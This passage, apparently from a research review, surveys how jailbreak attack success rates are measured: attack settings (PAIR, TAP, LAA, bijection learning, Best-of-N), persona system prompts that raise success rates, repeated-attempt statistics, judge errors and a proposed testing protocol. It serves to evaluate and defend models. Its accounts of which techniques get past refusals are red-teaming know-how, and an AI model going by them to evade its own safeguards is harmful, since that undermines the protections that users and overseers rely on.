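SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model's refusal rate can depend on its safeguards and the date of the test. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, asked several versions of the model for help evading DNA order screening. With OpenAI's biology classifiers off, the first version refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every request throughout.

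These requests contained no jailbreak, so the test measured whether the model refuses when asked directly. Between the two rounds, the model behind the classifiers went from almost never refusing to always refusing, but a tester who saw only the protected versions would have found no change. The result still matters for jailbreaks, because an attacker who got past the classifiers in the first version would have faced little further resistance. SecureBio gives this as its reason for wanting the model itself to refuse as well.

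Government institutes also test models with their safeguards off, to measure capability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes such a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result indicates what an attacker might gain from a successful jailbreak, but the test didn't measure how often jailbreaks succeed.

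### Whether the results can be compared

The tests differ in their attacks, in the safeguards they leave on and in what they count.

| Test | Attacks | Deployed safeguards | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco | Tree search and persuasion on all three models | Not modelled; cause of empty replies unknown | Share of attempts that four of five judges call harmful |
| OpenAI, fixed prompts | Prompts written to beat earlier GPT models | Off | Share of prompts refused |
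| OpenAI, multi-turn | Attackers that adapt to replies | Off | Share of cases with no failure in $n$ attempts |
| Poireault, on Fable 5 | One known technique | New classifier on | Share of cases blocked |
| SecureBio | None | On and off | Share of direct requests refused |

Similar numbers from different rows are therefore a coincidence. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, and Fable 5.1 failed on 8.75% of Franco's tree searches (TAP). But Franco's requests cover ten categories of harm, and the TAP rate on cybersecurity alone was 1.1%. This lower rate doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is safer, because OpenAI's prompts came from different attackers and its test used a different rule for success.

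The seemingly conflicting results from FAR.AI and Franco may also be compatible, because a model can resist every reusable attack in a large sample and still occasionally fail against one tailored to a single request. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 among 1,500 combinations of techniques, where "universal" means that one combination works on at least three-quarters of requests. Franco, who calls the most robust models "reliably breakable", used an attacker that wrote new prompts for each request and succeeded about one time in 20 with its best method.

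Comparisons within one test are safer, provided the attacks and scoring stay the same. Franco's TAP and PAP results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 meet this condition, but those for Fable 5.1 only partly do. Gray Swan's tracker covers several developers' models, so it is a better basis for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Gemini 4 than the companies' separate tests.

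## Repeated measurement: configuration, chance and judging

Two models, or two styles of request, can differ in ASR because of how it is measured, even when the attacks and the judge stay the same. Every attack has settings the tester must choose, the models that write and answer the prompts pick their words partly at random, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing results that aren't comparable or on measurements with low validity.

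### One attack, many settings

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, treat an attack as a family of settings. They ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests in nine settings, combining three sets of instructions for the attacker model with one, two or three rounds of revision. A paper could honestly report any of three figures as PAIR's success rate against Mistral 7B: the best setting succeeded on 69% of requests, the average setting succeeded on 39.7%, and at least one of the nine worked on 88%.

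They propose that researchers publish the ASR of every setting they tried, along with two summaries. If $S(v)$ is the set of requests that setting $v$ breaks, $V$ the collection of settings and $P$ the set of all requests, the summaries are

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}, \qquad \mathrm{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in V} S(v)\right|}{|P|}.$$

The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) is near 0 when all settings of an attack work equally well and near 1 when the best setting works far better than the average. Suppose one attack has a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, and another has a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. Their mean ASRs are 16% and 40%, so the attack with the higher best ASR does worse on average across settings. Union coverage (UC) is the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeds.

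Both summaries depend on which settings the tester includes. PAIR's VSM on Mistral is 0.425 over all nine settings but 0.14 over the three with the most rounds, which average 59%. An attacker has little reason to stop after one round, so including the settings with few rounds makes PAIR look more erratic than an attacker would find it.

Union coverage also mixes the effect of the settings with luck, because Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ran each setting only once. Luck could therefore explain some of the gap between 69% and 88%, which they read as a sign that different instructions break different requests. PAIR's attacker can write new prompts each time, so repeating the best setting would probably break new requests too. If every request had a 69% chance of failing on each run, three runs of that setting alone would break 97% of requests. The real figure would be lower because requests differ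 in difficulty, but only repeat runs could show how much of the gap comes from changing the instructions.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal also tested bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in it. Across 36 settings on Mistral, the best ASR was 81% and the mean was 15.9%, while 100% of requests succeeded under at least one setting. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same three figures were 17%, 2.7% and 43%. Six of the 36 settings leave all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, so the request arrives in plain English, and the 81% comes from one of these. The 30 settings that change the alphabet average 6% on Mistral, with a maximum of 28%. A Mistral model of the same size fulfilled 67% of plain requests in *SORRY-Bench*, so the 81% may have little to do with encoding. They don't report a rate for plain requests that would settle this.

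### The same attack under different system prompts

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack prompts fixed and changed the target's system prompt. They define an operational state as the condition that earlier context puts a model in. They compared a default state with five others, each created by a system prompt describing a personality strong in one of psychology's "Big Five" traits. They tested seven open models on 50 AdvBench requests with three attacks: PAIR, AutoDAN-Liu and LAA, which uses the model's scores for possible next tokens. The table shows LAA's success rates in per cent on five of the models, as judged by GPT-4.

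| Model | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88 | 84 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

By default, the smaller Llama 2 model looks safer than the larger one, but with the conscientious persona it fails four times as often. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are two points apart by default and 42 points apart with the extraverted persona. Without an attack, every model refused every request in every state, so the personas alone did not produce harmful answers.

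ASRs also fell, with AutoDAN-Liu's dropping from 54% to 2% on Llama 3.1 under the agreeable persona. That persona's system prompt may have encouraged refusals because it describes someone who values morality and tries to do the right thing, although Park and colleagues call their system prompts irrelevant to safety.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona had a higher ASR than the default. This is weak evidence, because if the five personas and the default differed only by chance, at least one persona would still beat the default in about five-sixths of combinations, or 17.5 out of 21. The large shifts are much stronger evidence. A rise from 1 to 29 successes out of 50 isn't due to chance, and on all 520 AdvBench requests the same persona raised LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 1.5% to 53.9%.

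The size of the effect still depends on the requests and other settings. On two other request sets, LAA never succeeded against Llama 2 7B in any state. The default rate of 2% also depends partly on the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token. Park and colleagues set it to zero, so the model always picks the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, which LAA's creators used, the default rate was 20% and the gaps between personas narrowed.

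Ordinary instructions had similar effects. With 15 role prompts that users shared online, such as one for an English tutor, LAA's success rate ranged from 10% to 86% on Llama 2 7B and from 4% to 64% on Llama 2 13B. The wording of a persona also mattered. On Llama 2 13B, the success rate with the agreeable persona was 6% in its original wording and averaged 18% over ten paraphrases. The average success rate over the paraphrases was higher for all five personas, but the order of the personas stayed the same.

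### What an average hides about repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If request $i$ succeeds with probability $\theta_i$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the expected share of $n$ requests broken within $N$ attempts is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1-\theta_i)^N\right].$$

Suppose two models both have a single-attempt ASR of 2%. The first has a 2% chance of failing on each request, so with 100 attempts per request an attacker breaks $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, of the requests. The second always fails on 2% of requests and never fails on the rest, so its ASR is still 2% after 100 attempts. Single-attempt ASR estimates only the average of the $\theta_i$, which is the same for both models, while ASR over many attempts also depends on how the $\theta_i$ vary across requests.

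Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this spread with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for probabilities with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and their formula for repeated attempts is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j}.$$

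The table applies these formulas to four invented models, all with a single-attempt ASR of 2%.

| How the chances are spread | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| Uneven ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 49$) | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| Very uneven ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 4.9$) | 11% | 27% | 42% |
| 2% of requests always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

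When the number of attempts $N$ is large, the share of unbroken requests shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. Ten times as many attempts reduce that share to about a tenth of its former size when $\alpha$ is 1, but only to about 79% of it when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

Feng and colleagues tested the method with three attacks on two models, using 159 HarmBench requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points. Using each request's observed success rate directly in the first formula gave an average error of 12 points, because this approach treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

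They also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, randomly altering letters did worse on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes. By 15 attempts it had overtaken ADV-LLM, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The ranking of two styles of request could also reverse as the number of attempts grows.

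The Beta distribution assumes that every request has some chance of failing, however small. This matters for safety claims because the predicted ASR then always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Testing can't easily refute the assumption, since 100 refusals in a row are still consistent with a failure chance of up to 3% per attempt.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random, 100 harmless replies to one request will produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

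### Randomness in generation and judging

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much ASRs change when a tester repeats parts of an evaluation. They ran four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each attack with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and used two sizes of Llama Guard to judge the replies.

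Monteuuis and colleagues' main change was to count a success only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge that they compared. PAIR's ASR fell from 96% to 80%, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Requiring ten verdicts made no difference when the judge's temperature was zero, so they attribute the whole drop to randomness in the judge. The largest effect was on Crescendo, an attack that approaches the harmful request over several turns. Its ASR under the ten-verdict rule was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.

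Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict inflates the ASR, but the stricter rule would lower it even if single verdicts were right on average. A reply that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row. Taking the majority of several verdicts would reduce the noise without making the test so much harder to pass. (Their introduction describes a higher judge temperature as raising the ASR, while their results show it falling.)

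Changing the target model's temperature also moved ASRs, by up to 18 points in no consistent direction. Changing the seed usually moved them by no more than 20 points, but by 50 in one group of tests. Requiring ten harmful verdicts before accepting an attack prompt during the search raised its later ten-verdict ASR by 12 to 30 points, so two papers could report very different results for the same attack.

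Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a commercial model's replies fully repeatable. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each, Claude Haiku 4.5's replies were identical 98.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%.

The number of harmful requests behind the main results is unclear. Monteuuis and colleagues mention a ten-prompt test set in one place and 1,000 prompts in another, although JailbreakBench, their source, has only 100 harmful requests. The rates of 96%, 80%, 86% and 32% would all fit ten requests run five times each. If only ten requests were used, a different ten could give quite different results.

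### From keyword rules to graded scores

Keyword rules, which only look for refusal phrases, take little compute and are consistent, but they are often wrong. When Park and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 100 replies, a keyword rule matched 62% of the labels and counted 53% of the failed attacks as successful. GPT-4 matched 92% of the labels and counted 5% of the failed attacks as successful.

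Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge that also measures how useful the reply is. A language model reads the seed request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5 and converts to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

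Suppose a cookery chatbot is meant to decline gardening questions but answers one about repotting a fern. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores $(0.75 + 0.5)/2$, or about 0.63. A reply that praises ferns without explaining how to repot one might be rated 1 and 2, for a score of about 0.13. A keyword rule would count both replies as full successes.

Souly and colleagues compared nine judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword rule's scores were on average 0.48 too high, while StrongREJECT's were 0.01 too high. The keyword rule's ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so attacks that people rated as weaker tended to rank higher. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.85.

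One reason is that attacks that get past refusals often make the answers worse. To separate willingness from ability, Souly and colleagues applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. The attacks that led to the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o also scored lower on harmless multiple-choice questions when these attacks were applied to them. An unusual style may therefore raise the share of replies that aren't refusals while lowering the share that are useful.

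An average graded score of 0.5 could mean that the model fully answered half the requests or half-answered all of them. Converting scores into successes requires a threshold, and Franco's results showed that moving it can change which of two models looks safer.

### Judges that err more on some styles

A style can change how a judge labels a reply as well as how the model responds. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model retell them as stories. A human annotator gave the retold replies the same labels as the originals. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that each of four judges missed and the percentage of harmless replies it flagged.

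| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, story | Flagged, original | Flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama Guard | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

These errors alone could make the ASR appear to differ between styles. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to half of plain requests and half of fictional ones, writing ordinary prose for the plain requests and stories for the fictional ones. With these error rates, the measured ASR would be 55% for plain requests and 39% for fictional ones using the HarmBench judge, and 54% and 58% using Llama Guard. A tester using the HarmBench judge would conclude that fiction made the model safer, and a tester using Llama Guard would conclude that it made the model slightly less safe, although the true rate of harmful replies was the same for both styles.

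Retelling replies as news reports had smaller effects, and bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. Eiras and colleagues didn't test verse or encoded text, but there are reasons to expect more errors on both. A judge that relies on explicit words may miss harm in a metaphor, and one that can't decode a reply can't assess it. With fiction, people might also disagree about whether a character's description of a crime would help a reader commit it.

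Judges' accuracy depends on the attack method as well as the style. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five attacks. On a balanced subset, four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the clear refusals. These judges are therefore poor at hard cases, but they would do better on a full set of replies.

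Schwinn and colleagues then multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 random variants of a request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless reply. The correction ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged ones. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse.

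Such errors may also explain part of the disagreement between the two judges in the COLD-Attack experiments.

### A protocol for testing one attribute

To test whether verse makes a model more likely to comply, a tester could start with 200 seed requests and rewrite each one four times in verse and four times in prose that matches the verse in length, metaphor and vocabulary. Each set of four should use several rewriting models and instructions, so that the result doesn't depend on one model's style.

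Before anyone sees the target's replies, two people should check whether the same answer would satisfy both each rewrite and its seed request. If a rewrite adds to, narrows or changes the request, the tester should replace the rewrite or drop the request from both conditions, because dropping only the verse version would leave the two conditions with different requests.

The target then answers every rewrite five times at the temperature its users normally get. It also answers each plain request 20 times, so that all three conditions have 20 attempts per request, for 12,000 replies in total. With equal attempts, the tester can fairly compare how many requests fail at least once. The tester should publish the ASR of each rewriting method as well as the average, and repeat the test under a few ordinary system prompts.

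The judge should compare each reply with the seed request and run at temperature zero. People should label a random sample of replies from each condition, including replies the judge considered safe. If the judge misses a share $u$ of harmful replies in one condition and flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, a measured ASR of $m$ implies a true rate of

$$p = \frac{m - f}{1 - f - u}.$$

In the fiction example, the HarmBench judge's 39% becomes $(0.39 - 0.14)/(1 - 0.14 - 0.36)$, or 50%, which is the true rate. The correction works only if the labelled replies resemble the rest, which evidently wasn't the case for MLCommons' published error rates. It also needs many labels. If a judge misses six of 50 harmful replies, as the HarmBench judge did on the original replies, its true miss rate could be from 6% to 24%.

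The last step is to calculate how uncertain the difference is. For each request $i$, let $d_i$ be its success rate in verse minus its success rate in matched prose, averaged over all rewrites and replies. With $n$ requests, the estimated effect and its standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \Delta)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\Delta$. Suppose the ASR is 40% in verse and 30% in matched prose, and the $d_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference is then 10 percentage points, plus or minus 5.5. Treating the 4,000 replies in each condition as independent would wrongly shrink the margin to about two points. The 20 replies to each request mostly show how the model treats that request, so adding more replies per request can't make up for having too few requests.

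This interval doesn't include uncertainty about the judge. To include it, the tester can resample the 200 requests with replacement, keeping each request's replies together, resample the human labels within each condition, and recalculate the corrected difference. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that covers both sources of error.
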